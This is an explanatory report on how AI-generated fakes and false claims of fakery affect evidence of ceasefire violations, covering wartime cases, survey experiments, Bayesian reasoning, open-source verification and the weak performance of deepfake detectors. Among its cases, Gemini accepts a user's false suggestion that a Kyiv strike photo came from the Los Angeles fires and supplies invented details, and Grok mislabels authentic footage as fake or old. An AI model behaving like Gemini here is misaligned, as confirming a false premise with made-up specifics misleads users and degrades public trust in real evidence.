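Days after the Minab strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Accounts in the Iranian diaspora opposition called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot write that the photograph was later verified as authentic. They note that Iran's government, which had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, now saw its evidence dismissed the same way. The accusers were not officials, and the government that had carried out the strike did not have to make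 the accusation itself.

The best-known false accusation of fakery in 2026 concerned a video of the first press briefing of the war by Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, on 12 March. Rumours of his death were already circulating, and users shared a blurred still in which he seemed to have six fingers, concluding that the video was AI-generated and that he was dead. Replies from Grok, the chatbot built into X, described the sixth finger as "a classic AI artifact", but fact-checkers at Snopes and PolitiFact showed that it was the bulge of his palm.

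Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, reports that Netanyahu then posted a video from a café on 15 March, holding up both hands. Sceptics replied that his coffee ought to have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Two Northwestern University researchers got mixed results when they analysed the footage, but they read the date on the screen as 2026. PolitiFact matched the café's beams and shelves to a video from the previous September, and the café published pictures of the visit. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, reports that three expert teams tested the café video and found no significant evidence of manipulation, but Grok labelled it a deepfake. When Netanyahu posted another video, filmed outdoors, a Community Note (X's crowd-written label for misleading posts) called it fake because a ring seemed to vanish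 from his finger.

This was largely a perceived deepfake, since viewers came to doubt it on their own. They had some reason to be wary. A fabricated video of Netanyahu lying on rubble was already circulating, and in the first days of the war his own account had posted a clip in which he appeared to speak Farsi. Spanish fact-checkers found that the clip's audio was AI-generated, the EBU reports.

Officials also make accusations of fakery. On 18 July 2026 the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reported in *Минобороны раскрыло фейк о поднятии флага Украины в Константиновке* (2026) the defence ministry's claim that a video of Ukrainian soldiers raising their flag in Kostyantynivka was AI-generated. Russia had announced the capture of the city two weeks earlier. The ministry said that a figure in a window moves unnaturally, the flag behaves oddly, the soldiers' mouths stay shut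 during an address, the uniforms are too clean and somebody deliberately lowered the picture quality. Clean uniforms and poor resolution prove little, since plenty of authentic army footage has both. Movement is better evidence, but it needs checking frame by frame, and no independent analyst seems to have published such a check. Either side may be lying about this video. RFE/RL reports that near Kupyansk, a Ukrainian officer posted videos of himself walking through a town that Moscow claimed to hold, and these also drew Russian accusations that they were AI-generated.

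An authentic picture can also lose its value as evidence when people or chatbots wrongly call it old. DW found that Grok had tied real footage from Minab to a 2014 attack on a school in Pakistan. Grok also misidentified a July 2025 Associated Press photograph of a girl in Gaza City as a picture of a Yazidi girl in Iraq, and many users repeated this as proof of a hoax. AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* cites a Digital Forensic Research Lab analysis of more than 100,000 X posts, which found that Grok struggled with fact-checking during the June 2025 war.

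### False satellite images

Satellite images look official and are hard for laypeople to judge. In March 2026, commercial satellite companies were also limiting public access to sharp images of the war zone to prevent their use in targeting, and fakes filled some of the gap.

The *Tehran Times*, a state-linked newspaper, posted two images that it said showed "an American radar in Qatar" before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) reports that the "before" picture matched a February 2025 Google Earth image of a United States naval base in Bahrain, down to the position of each vehicle. The "after" picture was fake, as its buildings had changed shape in ways that damage does not cause. Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, however, and authentic images from two satellite companies showed damage there.

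Another fake came from an X account posing as MizarVision, a Shanghai firm that analyses satellite images. It showed burning oil tanks in Qatar. The tank layout was real, but the smoke plumes were all at nearly the same stage, which suggests that someone had cloned them. The company had warned in February that it had no accounts on X.

Forged satellite images like these are more directly relevant to ceasefire agreements than flag videos are, because a satellite image may be the main evidence of heavy weapons in a closed zone that patrols cannot enter. Adding a howitzer to a field is a smaller edit than making a radar station look destroyed. No such forgery appears to have surfaced in a monitored ceasefire, and a monitoring mission that buys its images directly from the satellite operator is less exposed to forgeries than the public is.

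### Older deceptions, and the missing counts

People still regularly share old footage with false captions. Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026) records that in October 2026 people shared a video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as a strike on Israel. Early in the 2026 war, a viral clip said to show a drone attack on the American embassy in Riyadh in fact showed an earlier car accident. After the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, the fact-checking site PolitiFact found AI-generated images, footage taken out of context, and clips from video games and flight simulators.

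The same source may use several methods. In August 2026 a Russian military channel, Voin DV, responded to Ukrainian flag videos by posting its own. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 15, 2026* (2026) judged that some were probably AI-generated or altered, and that others were older footage presented as recent.

Nobody knows what share of wartime deception is synthetic. Alimardani and Gregory say that AI content reached an industrial level in the June 2025 war, whereas recycled images, fake live streams and game clips were common in the wars in Armenia, Ukraine and Gaza. By 4 March 2026 Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought that the new Iran war might already hold the record for viral AI-generated images and videos in a conflict. These are the impressions of people who look at such material every day, and they are probably right that AI content is increasing, but none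 of them gives a share. ISW's 35 videos cannot be turned into a share either, because nobody has counted the recycled or staged flag videos from the same months. Fact-checkers also choose what to check by how far it has spread, so a tally of their work would cover only viral fakes.

### How quickly the checks came

Dates and audience figures exist for only some cases. The publication date of a fact-check is the latest the fake could have been exposed, and investigators may have known about it earlier.

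| Recording | Appeared | Published check | Recorded spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evin prison gate clip | 23 June 2025 | 28 July 2025 at the latest | Sky News and the BBC shared it |
| Netanyahu's "six fingers" briefing (authentic) | 12 March 2026 | 13 March 2026 | "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms, 9–17 March |
| "American radar in Qatar" | After 28 February 2026 | 29 March 2026 at the latest | More than 950,000 views |
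| Kostyantynivka flag videos | 15 June 2026 | The same day | No count |
| Druzhkivka artillery strike | 15 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 at the latest | No count |

A clip of a damaged skyscraper in Riyadh that appeared after a Houthi attack on the city on 18 November 2026 fits the same pattern. Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026), published two days after the attack, relied on two online detection tools and the clip's absence from established news coverage. This is weaker evidence than a mismatched flag or a copied Google Earth image.

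A fact-check finished in one or two days is fast, but that is still slow for a commander deciding whether to return fire. In Netanyahu's case, an early check did not end the matter because the doubters moved on to the next video. View counts measure how many screens a fake reached, not how many people believed it.

### Few documented fakes of ceasefire violations

None of the Ukrainian or Iranian fakes purports to show a breach of a ceasefire in force. The Evin clip came closest, one day before the truce of 24 June 2025. A month into that truce, Alimardani and Gregory wrote that the "war over reality" was continuing, but they gave no example of a faked violation. The Riyadh clip is a borderline case because the Houthis' April 2022 truce with the Saudi-led coalition formally lapsed that October, but both sides largely observed it for years afterwards.

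Few if any fakes about violations of the Gaza and Lebanon truces seem to have been documented. The authentic Gaza footage that people wrongly called AI-generated or old, including the July 2025 photograph of the girl, dates from months when no truce was in force. DW mentions false satellite images from the 2025 confrontation between India and Pakistan but links none to a breach of the truce that ended it. Thailand and Cambodia are a partial exception, because they disputed evidence while a truce was in force.

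The scarcity may be real. Israel has announced many of its strikes in Lebanon and Gaza during the truces and defended them as responses to the other side's breaches, which leaves little reason to argue over whether a video is authentic. Fact-checkers may also be missing cases, because they follow the large audiences that open war attracts, and a single shell in a buffer zone seldom goes viral. They would never see a forged clip sent privately to a joint commission.

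## Does dismissing authentic evidence as fake work?

In recent wars, officials and ordinary users have repeatedly called authentic recordings fake, but those cases do not show whether doing so helped the accused. Researchers have tested the tactic mainly through surveys about politicians in peacetime. The field evidence comes from open warfare, especially in Sudan, and none of it concerns a monitored ceasefire.

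The American law professors Chesney and Citron, who named the liar's dividend, reasoned in *Deep Fakes* (2019) that fabricated recordings would help liars "avoid accountability for things that are in fact true". They considered lawsuits, regulation, tools for exposing fakes, and an "alibi service" that would log a person's life to disprove forgeries, but concluded that none of these would solve the problem.

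Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, distinguish the deliberate dismissal of authentic evidence as fake from a slower process they call evidentiary erosion, in which authentic recordings become easier for anyone to dismiss. A monitoring mission might answer a lying spokesman by publishing its findings quickly, but it has much less influence over what a whole population is ready to believe.

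### Experiments with politicians

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on the tactic, five online surveys of 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Most read about it, but some participants in two of the surveys watched the video instead. In four surveys, participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement claiming that the story was false or the video a deepfake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. Finally, participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

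Pooled across the surveys, falsely dismissing a written report as fake raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when the claim appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when it blamed opponents. Political psychologists count 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one. In the first survey, 44 per cent of those who read about a scandal and saw no response declined to support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a false claim. Support rose slightly even among voters of the other party.

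The claim mostly failed against video. Schiff and colleagues tested both statements in two surveys, and only one of the four comparisons showed a significant gain, of 0.14 standard deviations for blaming opponents in November 2022. They offer several possible reasons for this exception, including that a recent election may have sharpened party loyalties and that the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 per cent since the first survey. The wording may also explain part of the gap between text and video, because the statement about video alleged that somebody had made a deepfake, which is harder to believe than that a news story is wrong.

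In a survey that used only written scandals, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim of misinformation with a plain denial. The claim did better by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference that chance could easily produce, so a politician may gain almost as much by saying "I didn't do it". Support for the politician also rose in surveys that found no significant drop in belief in the story. Only the fifth survey, which asked whether the politician "really said" the words, found such a drop, from 44 per cent to about 35. Some people may therefore reward a politician for fighting back without being persuaded that the story is false.

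The last of these answers date from November 2022, more than two years before realistic AI video with matching sound came into general use. Participants then had good reason to think video was hard to fake, and that belief probably protected authentic video from being dismissed as fake.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, repeated the video test in Germany in early 2024 and got a different result. Each of their 182 participants, mostly students, watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech and saw an allegation that the speaker was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the false claim and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. Participants who read the false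 claim were also more inclined to think the clip had been manipulated.

The size of this gain is misleading because the false claim was compared with an apology, which is a confession. Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent, a gap they acknowledge. They estimate that only 0.20 of the 1.22 points the false claim gained over the apology came through suspicion of the clip. Much of the rest probably reflects the damage done by admitting to being drunk at work. An apology also confirms that a clip is authentic, so it may have reduced suspicion as much as the false claim increased it.

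Still, the German design is closer to a ceasefire dispute than the American one in one respect. Grohmann and colleagues point out that half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to participants, and familiarity makes people more likely to accept something as true. Footage of a shell landing is usually new to viewers.

A third party can also make authentic evidence less credible by calling it fake. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch participants an authentic video in which Frans Timmermans, a senior European Commission politician, promoted the EU's climate programme. Some then read an invented fact-check that either called the video a deepfake or, more mildly, said it contained inaccurate claims. Both versions lowered the video's credibility, and the effect was still present three days later. Participants found the deepfake accusation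 less believable than the milder one, but it lowered the video's credibility about as much. Neither version changed support for the climate programme. If the same holds for a disputed shelling, a false fact-check could make a recording less credible without changing what people want done about the war.

No published experiment seems to have repeated these tests since convincing AI video became common, but there are signs that people no longer trust video by default. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), participants correctly classified only 64 per cent of authentic clips and took the rest for AI-generated. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found about 80 per cent accuracy for authentic still images. The two figures do not show a trend, because the materials differ. People who know that a test contains fakes also look for them harder than people scrolling through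 their phones.

### Perceived deepfakes and the war in Sudan

People may take authentic material to be AI-generated, making it a "perceived deepfake", even when no official has called it fake. Researchers at University College Cork collected nearly 5,000 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. Gizmodo reports that a large portion of them wrongly described authentic pictures and videos as fake. According to Lab Manager, some users had stopped trusting any footage of the invasion, and the researchers warned that teaching people about deepfakes may undermine their trust in real video. One authentic video of President Putin showed a glitch as his hand moved towards a microphone, and Ukraine's supporters concluded that he was a hologram.

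People often reject a recording more because they distrust its publisher than because of anything in it. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians cheering at an aid site in Rafah run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an organisation with American and Israeli backing. Many people called it AI-generated, but the forensics specialist Hany Farid found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot argue that viewers were right to distrust the foundation but wrong about the footage. As with the photograph of the Minab graves, the doubters were already hostile to the publisher. Such doubt can be dangerous. During the June 2025 war, Alimardani and Rigot write, many Iranians distrusted Israel's warnings of coming strikes, and AI-generated emergency alerts were circulating alongside the real ones.

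The closest study of such reactions comes from Sudan, where the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) analysed comments under X posts about disputed recordings.

In March 2024 Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted an AI-generated recording in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order an attack on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82.1 per cent expressed distrust and 9.4 per cent trust. But AI or fabrication accounted for only 10.3 per cent of the reasons that Mohamed identified, so the 82.1 per cent overstates how many commenters recognised the recording as fake. The most common reason, at 37 per cent, was distrust of Gould. Other commenters disputed Gould's facts or declared their support for the army. Some 16 per cent of the reasons came from people who accepted the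 recording and objected only to Gould's interpretation of it, for instance by arguing that the army had good military grounds for such an order.

Mohamed's other main case is a clear attempt at the liar's dividend. In July 2023 Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, said that a leaked conversation in which he and two others voiced contentious views on the 2018 revolution was AI-generated. The recording was authentic. Of 105 comments, 91.4 per cent distrusted Ardol's claim and 1.9 per cent accepted it. About a third of the reasons were technical, as commenters did not believe that software could produce several people talking over one another with in-jokes and local slang. That was a sensible argument in 2023, but it is much weaker now. Other reasons did not depend on technology and may remain persuasive for longer. Several commenters thought Ardol too unimportant for anyone to bother faking,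 and others cited his already bad reputation.

Doubt was much more widespread where part of the public had a reason to want the evidence to be fake. Early in Sudan's war, the army's supporters spread a rumour that the commander of the Rapid Support Forces, known as Hemedti, had died, and they dismissed later recordings of him as fakes. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, surveyed 378 people who had seen a later video of Hemedti. Of these, 52.6 per cent believed it was real, and the rest thought it was fake or were unsure. Mohamed suggests that many wanted the rumour to be true because they saw his death as a punishment or hoped it would end the war. Prominent politicians had also endorsed the rumour.

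The percentages for comments are weak evidence of what the public believes. Mohamed took the most-liked comments under single posts on one platform, removed those with profanity and classified the rest by judgement. Likes favour popular opinions, and people who comment on war news are probably more partisan than those who only read it. The commenters were also not asked whether they believed the recordings. The finding that people judged recordings largely by who posted them and whom they hurt is more reliable than the exact percentages, because it appears in every case and fits the episodes from Gaza and Iran.

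### What a denial should be worth

Suppose one army alleges that the other has fired into a buffer zone, and a video of the explosion appears. How far a reasonable observer should believe in the violation depends on how likely it was beforehand and on how much more often such a video appears after a real violation than without one. Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

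The prior odds are the odds of a violation before anyone sees the video, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance that the video would appear after a real violation, divided by the chance that it would appear without one.

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a violation took place. If a video appears after 60 per cent of real violations and in 5 per cent of cases where none took place, seeing one multiplies the odds by 60/5, or 12. The odds become 12 to 1, a probability of 12/13, or 92 per cent. If easily made fakes raise the 5 per cent to 30, a video only doubles the odds, and the probability is 67 per cent. The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same kind of reasoning to define the liar's dividend as one minus the credibility of an authentic recording. By that measure, fakes raise the dividend here from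 8 per cent to 33, even if the accused army says nothing.

A second signal restores most of the lost confidence if it is independent of the video. Suppose an acoustic sensor reports a blast, and such a report is ten times as likely after a real violation as without one. The odds of a real violation then rise from 2:1 to 20:1, a probability of about 95 per cent. A witness who has only seen the clip online adds no evidence, and a forger may prepare a false witness along with the false video. If that possibility makes the second report only twice as likely after a real violation as without one, the probability rises only to 80 per cent.

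The starting odds matter as much as the fakes do.

| Probability of a violation before the video | After the video, few fakes | After the video, many fakes | Many fakes and an independent second signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 18% | 69% |
| 50% | 92% | 67% | 95% |
| 80% | 98% | 89% | 99% |

Fakes do the most harm in a quiet ceasefire, where violations are rare and an observer has little reason beyond the video to believe one occurred. Where the parties shoot every day, as they did in the Donbas, one more violation is easy to believe with or without a video. It is harder there to establish who fired, which requires a similar calculation for each possible culprit.

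These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often false videos of violations appear during a monitored ceasefire, and the few documented cases suggest that 30 per cent is too high for now. Fakes also accompany real attacks, as the clip of Evin prison did. If such fakes raised the 60 per cent to 75, the probability after the video would rise from 67 to 71 per cent.

The same rule applies to the denial. If an army denies every allegation, its denial of this one gives the observer no information. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 67 per cent. If the army always denies false allegations but admits to a fifth of its real violations, a denial is 0.8 times as likely from a guilty army as from an innocent one, and the probability falls to 62 per cent. A denial from an army that admits to half of its violations could lower it to 50 per cent. A denial therefore helps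 a party most when it has a record of admitting violations, but a lie from such a party would also do the most harm. If a denial includes something checkable, such as the original file of the same clip from February, that is new evidence, and the observer should weigh it separately.

By this standard, the Americans in the fifth survey may have been reasonable to lower their belief from 44 to 36 per cent. The rule gives roughly that drop if guilty politicians claim misinformation 70 per cent as often as innocent ones do. A denial can also remind people of a risk they had overlooked. Someone who had never considered that the video might be synthetic has reason to move from 92 per cent towards 67, but someone who had already allowed for it should not lower the figure again because a spokesman mentions AI.

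### Whose belief matters in a ceasefire

The experiments and the comments from Sudan all concern members of the public. The results may apply to the public during a ceasefire, though a politician's offensive remark is very different from a shelling that kills someone. People's loyalty to their own side is stronger in an armed conflict than in American party politics, which could make them more willing to accept their side's denials and ignore the other side's.

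There is little beyond anecdote to show whether dismissing authentic evidence as fake works on military commanders. Schiff and colleagues mention a failed military coup in Gabon, prompted in part by an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake. The case suggests that soldiers can act on such a claim, but Gabon was not at war, and the plotters may have wanted a pretext more than they believed the claim. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a lie needs only to create "an interval of doubt", even if it doesn't survive checking. A commander may have to decide during that interval whether to retaliate, though doubt could also help a ceasefire if it makes the commander wait.

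Nobody has tested monitors in this way. They are trained, can ask for the original file, and can sometimes visit the crater, so a bare denial should sway them less than it sways the public. But even specialists disagreed about the video of the strike on Borhan Street in Tehran, and a party could cite such a disagreement in a joint commission that decides by consensus.

Guarantor governments, the outside states that promise to uphold a ceasefire, often have satellites and intelligence services, so they have the least need for videos filmed by villagers. They may also have reasons not to act against an ally. The ally's denial can then be useful to them even if no one in the government believes it, because officials can say that the facts are in dispute. A survey of belief would not detect this benefit, and no study appears to have looked for it.

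## How do investigators verify a video of an alleged violation?

When an army calls a video fake, investigators can test the claim. Open-source investigators, who establish facts from publicly available material, have a fairly settled procedure for this, most of which comes from open warfare. Columbia Journalism Review traces the procedure's rise to the Arab Spring and the Syrian civil war, when reporting in person became too dangerous.

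One Ukrainian clip is a good example of the steps because it dates from either the last days of a monitored ceasefire or the first days of a war. On 4 March 2022, Russia's defence ministry posted a 38-second video on YouTube of a missile hitting a building. The caption said an Inokhodets, a Russian military drone, had destroyed a command post of the Aidar battalion, a Ukrainian volunteer unit, in the Donetsk region. Jarvis and Taylor, in *Struck by a Drone, Verified by Humans*, describe how they checked the video.

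### Saving the clip and finding the place

Social media platforms compress uploads and strip out their metadata, the information a camera stores about time, place and device. An investigator who expects a dispute therefore looks for the earliest copy, saves it with the web address, account name and time of download, and computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the whole file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, so anyone who later receives the file can use the hash to check that it is the one the investigator saved. The hash cannot show what happened to the file before then. Signed provenance records are meant to document that history.

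The next step is to trace the uploader. Here it was the ministry, which had a motive because Russian propaganda used Aidar as its main example of Ukrainian extremism. Jarvis and Taylor treated the caption as a set of claims to check, though a motive does not make a clip false. When the uploader is anonymous, investigators look at the account's age and earlier posts. *Putting Principles into Practice*, by Minogue, Allen and colleagues, mentions a staged video that fooled people who had not noticed that the first copy came from an account with no earlier posts.

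Jarvis and Taylor then ran still frames through a reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures online. Every copy they found had appeared after the ministry's. This makes it less likely that the ministry had recycled old footage, but the footage could still be old if nobody had published it before.

The investigators had to locate the scene from a grainy thermal image without street signs. It showed a small river, narrower than a building, that ran up to a straight road, a distinctive pattern of what looked like dirt tracks, and few houses. An arrow on the drone's display kept pointing the same way relative to the ground, so they guessed that it marked north, and drone operators on Twitter agreed. They extracted the rivers of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions from a free online map, divided the area into a grid and followed the rivers on satellite images. The scene matched Starohnativka,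 a village in the Donetsk region close to the front line.

### Working out the time

The strike could have happened at any time between 2014, when the Donbas war began, and 4 March 2022. Google Earth images showed no blast damage to the compound up to October 2020. The video also shows a nearby house with a roof extension built between August and October 2020, so the drone footage dates from after August 2020.

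News reports and tweets narrowed the possible dates further. They had described shelling around Starohnativka for years, but mentioned fighting inside the village only from about 21 February 2022. One outlet reported a house destroyed there on 24 February, and Russian-backed forces held the village by 26 February. Jarvis and Taylor thought 24 or 25 February was most likely, but rated their confidence in the date as low because free satellite images were too coarse to show the damage, the weather had been cloudy and they had no local witness.

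Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February, so a strike on the 25th would have been an act of open war. A strike on the 22nd would have come while the OSCE mission was still monitoring the Minsk ceasefire, although President Putin said that day that the Minsk agreements no longer existed. The investigators had identified the exact building but could not say with confidence whether the strike violated the ceasefire.

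Thermal footage has no usable shadows. A daylight clip often does, and the length of a shadow gives the height of the sun. Suppose that the farmer in the invented buffer zone films a second shell on 12 March, and that the village lies at Starohnativka's latitude, 47.5 degrees north. In the picture a person 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow 2.5 metres long on flat ground. The sun's elevation above the horizon, h, is the angle whose tangent is 1.8/2.5, or 0.72, which is about 36 degrees. Elevation depends on place, date and time:

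sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

Here φ is the latitude and δ is the sun's declination, its angle north or south of the equator, which changes with the date. H is the hour angle, the time from solar noon (when the sun is highest) expressed as 15 degrees per hour. On 12 March δ is about −3.2 degrees, and H is 22 degrees, so the farmer filmed about an hour and a half before or after solar noon. Shadows there point north-west in the morning and north-east in the afternoon, so the direction of the shadow shows which it was.

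The same formula can test the southern army's claim that the footage dates from February, before the ceasefire began on 1 March. At this latitude the sun does not reach 36 degrees between about 10 October and 3 March, so the shadow appears to rule out February. But if the shadow was actually 2.6 metres long, the earliest possible date moves back to 28 February, the last day before the ceasefire. A slight slope or a slouching figure could cause an error of that size. Shadows can expose a date that is wrong by weeks or a time that is wrong by hours, but they rarely show whether a clip was filmed just before or just after a deadline.

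### Identifying the weapon and grading the answers

Jarvis and Taylor could see smoke and flame behind the projectile, which ruled out a mortar bomb or an artillery shell. They compared its path with the ministry's own demonstration videos of the drone, in which its missiles either stayed near the centre of the picture or curved sharply in from the wing. This projectile flew in a straight line from the upper right corner. They concluded that the drone may only have been observing while something else fired. If so, the ministry's caption misidentified the weapon, though it gave the correct region.

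Fragments on the ground are better evidence. Investigators can compare them with identified weapons in databases such as the Open Source Munitions Portal, which PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) recommends. WITNESS's *Filming the Aftermath of Aerial Attacks* (2025) advises people who film strike sites to record a crater's width and depth and any markings on fragments, with a pen or coin nearby for scale, and to touch nothing. It also advises them to turn a full circle while filming to capture landmarks, the weather and the position of the sun. WITNESS describes how, after a chemical attack on Khan Sheikhoun in Syria, one investigator took soil samples from the crater while a colleague filmed the sampling, which helped protect the evidence against claims of mishandling.

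Fragments are also limited as evidence because they are easy to plant. Munitions themselves can be disputed, as landmines were between Thailand and Cambodia.

Investigators need to rate their confidence in each finding separately. For the Starohnativka video, the location is well established, the evidence for the date is weak, and the type of weapon is a reasoned guess. The video does not show who fired, so the evidence for that is the ministry's own claim of responsibility.

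### What generative AI changes

Until recently, matching a video to a real place was good evidence that it was authentic, because few people could fabricate such a match. In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, WITNESS staff warn against relying on this inference. They say that fakes which match a real place and are convincing in every physical detail are still uncommon, but they don't expect that to last.

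Investigators can spend days trying to locate a synthetic scene that matches no real place. Failing to find a match proves little, because an authentic clip of a bare field may match thousands of locations or none that anyone has photographed. Giancarlo Fiorella, director of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, described the problem at a Canadian security conference in November 2025. According to *Approaching Visual Investigations in the Age of AI Manipulation*, a briefing note on the talk, Fiorella thinks the established methods still work. But investigators increasingly lose time on AI-generated material that they can neither confirm nor refute, and publishing too early could damage their reputation. Fiorella's rule is not to treat unverifiable material as evidence. Following it protects a monitoring mission from forgeries, but the mission must also set aside authentic clips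 that show too little to check, and a forger can still take up a week of a small team's time.

Other fakes start from footage of a real place. In the largest test on crisis footage so far, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, took the first frame of 1,830 authentic clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. They used up to nine video generators to turn each frame into a fake clip. Geolocating the opening frame of such a fake would give the correct location, and its shadows would also be correct. The false part is the event, such as an explosion on a street where nothing exploded. Investigators therefore have to check the event separately, by looking for footage from other angles, damage on later satellite images and witnesses who were there. The drone video of Bilyi Kolodiaz, a genuine recording to which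 somebody added a soldier, was a simpler fake of this kind.

Chatbots are unreliable for verifying footage. WITNESS staff generated a grainy night video labelled as CCTV from the Gaza border, and ChatGPT suggested the Erez and Kerem Shalom crossings as the location without flagging that the scene was artificial. In another test, they added a false camera label, "10 October 2025, Gaza", to a news photograph of an explosion, creating fabricated evidence from the day the Gaza ceasefire took effect. None of the models tested on 11 October flagged the date as doubtful, though some did better later. When the staff showed Gemini a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv and suggested that it came from the Los Angeles fires, Gemini agreed and gave false details to fit. Answers that change with the wording of the question break a basic rule of open-source work, that other people must be able to repeat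 the steps and get the same result.

AI can also make an authentic image misleading. After a federal agent shot Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, people used AI tools to "enhance" images of the scene. Fiorella told a Canadian news channel that this contributed significantly to misinformation about the shooting (CP24, 2026). Some of the images falsely identified the agents. These tools invent plausible detail where the camera captured none, so an "enhanced" shoulder patch in a blurred image of a mortar crew could implicate the wrong army.

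### How well people and software recognise fakes

Investigators once looked for misaligned ears and painted-on teeth as signs that a face was AI-generated. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, warns that these flaws were common in faces generated in 2023 but are now rare, so a journalist who relies on them may confidently accept a fake as real.

Three tests from 2026 measured how often people judge video correctly. Liang and colleagues had 20 reviewers label clips as real, generated or uncertain. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues) used silent five-second clips of one person speaking in public. In *Synthetic Realities*, 87 participants watched historical scenes, film and media content, and nature footage.

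| Test | Material | Fakes that people recognised | Authentic clips that people recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Wars, disasters and other crises | 60.3% | 71.9% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Public speaking, no sound | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| *Synthetic Realities* | History, film and nature | 43% to 79%, depending on the method of generation | 64% |

Liang and colleagues' test most closely resembles the review of footage from a disputed shelling. Its reviewers wrongly judged authentic crisis clips to be generated 22.8 per cent of the time, an error that would benefit a party accused of a violation. They recognised only 40.7 per cent of the fakes from Seedance 2.0, the generator whose videos they missed most often.

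Still images are no easier to judge. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 lay people authentic and synthetic photographs of the sort that turn up in civil disputes, such as pictures of dented cars and spoiled food. The participants were right 64.8 per cent of the time overall, but did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators.

Detection software performed worse than its makers' figures suggest. Researchers usually score a detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen authentic clip. An AUC of 100 per cent is perfect, and 50 per cent is no better than chance. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. The detectors scored 75.6 to 94.3 per cent on another face-manipulation collection but only 44.0 to 69.7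 per cent on the new videos. Liang and colleagues found a similar fall with seven other detectors, whose average AUC ranged from 43.9 to 57.3 per cent depending on the generator.

Sharing a video made detection harder still. Liang and colleagues re-encoded clips, halved their resolution, cut them to eight frames a second and added a news badge, much like the changes a video goes through when people share it. AI models trained specifically to recognise generated video caught an average of 46.0 per cent of the fakes before these changes and 1.4 per cent afterwards. A mission that receives a clip after a dozen reposts can therefore expect almost no help from such a tool, which is another reason to find the earliest copy.

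*EA-Swin* (2026) presents contrary evidence. Its new detector correctly classified 98.7 per cent of clips from generators represented in its training data, and it also beat its rivals on unfamiliar generators. An older detector, ForgeLens, reached 97.7 per cent in the same comparison. But in Liang and colleagues' tests, ForgeLens had an AUC of about 58 per cent on a mix of generators weighted towards those that best fooled people. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. Detectors seem to do well when fakes resemble those in their training data, and a mission cannot know which generator a forger used.

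### Why a good detector can be wrong about most of what it flags

Even a very accurate detector has trouble when fakes are rare. Suppose a mission receives 10,000 clips, 100 of them fake, and its detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both fake and authentic clips.

- The detector flags 95 of the 100 fakes.
- It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 authentic clips, which is 495.
- Of the 590 flagged clips, 95 are fake, or about 16 per cent.

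The prior odds that a clip is fake are 1 to 99, and a flag is 19 times as likely on a fake as on an authentic clip, so by Bayes' rule the odds that a flagged clip is fake are only 19 to 99. The detector is much more useful for clearing clips than for identifying fakes, because only five of the 9,410 clips it doesn't flag are fake. It also wrongly flags 495 authentic clips, and a spokesman who wanted to dismiss any of them could cite the result.

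Human reviewers do worse under the same assumption. If they performed as Liang and colleagues' reviewers did, fewer than 3 per cent of the clips they labelled AI-generated would be fake.

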